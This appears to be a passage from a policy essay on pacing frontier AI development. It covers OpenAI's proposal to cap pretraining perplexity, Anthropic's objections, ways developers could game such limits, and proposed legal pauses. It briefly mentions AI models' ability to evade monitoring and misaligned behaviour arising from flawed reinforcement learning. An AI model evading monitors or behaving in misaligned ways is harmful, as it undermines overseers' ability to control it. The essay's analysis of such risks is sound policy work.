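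Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He suggested common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called more broadly for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes. Each step up in intelligence would first require safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

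The proposal keeps the structure of a safeguard-conditioned pause but replaces the dangerous capability evaluation with a numerical limit. A developer could not escape the limit by testing poorly for biological weapons capabilities, and it would have good reason to fund monitoring research, since reaching the monitoring milestone would lift the limit. But developers would be tempted to declare the milestone met too early.

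Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

A limit on loss misses what models learn after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

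Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily worsen its score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. A developer could do this more subtly by training a model to give one piece of text in every hundred a probability a billion times too low. The model's measured perplexity would rise by about 23 percent, and it could still be just as capable at most tasks.

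Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to recover a hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues warn that other cases would be unclear, such as a company changing its training objective or the way it splits text into pieces, which it might do for good technical reasons.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

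These objections apply most strongly to using perplexity alone, and Pachocki proposed using it with other measures. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures cover more of the danger, but they bring back the elicitation problem, because a developer could get a low score on an evasion test by testing weakly. Combining them with perplexity would make gaming harder, since a developer would have to distort both its training and its tests so that the results agreed.

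Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Capabilities could then jump quickly if someone stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit. Companies would also gain more from breaking the limit the longer it lasted, because this progress would accumulate.

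### Binding rivals as well

Amodei's outline would also let the government block commercial releases, internal use and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would, in effect, make the safeguard-conditioned pause a legal duty for every frontier developer under American law. That duty would lower c, the weekly cost of a pause, because an unprepared rival would have to stop too.

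Lifland thinks such decisions would probably involve contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A developer could still try to game the process by lobbying the agency or supplying favourable evidence. The plan is also far from becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

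American law would not directly bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. A lead of several months may be enough to keep c low for a pause of a few weeks, but it would not cover the 150-week wait in the example.

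Critics also object that such rules would entrench the leading companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The cost model gives the objection some support, because safeguards and tests are largely fixed costs. A company with $20 billion in revenue can spend $410 million on them, while a start-up might have to close. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards, and may favour standards they already meet.

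However, the leading companies usually reach a dangerous ability first, so they would be the first to stop, and the pause would give smaller competitors time to catch up. Public testing services and shared safeguards would reduce the fixed costs further.

Legislators could also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by placing its main duties on large developers. But an exempt company with a dangerous model could continue while a larger one paused, so the larger company would again lose more by pausing. Basing the exemption on what a model can do, rather than on its developer's revenue, would prevent this, but small developers would then have to test their models to qualify.
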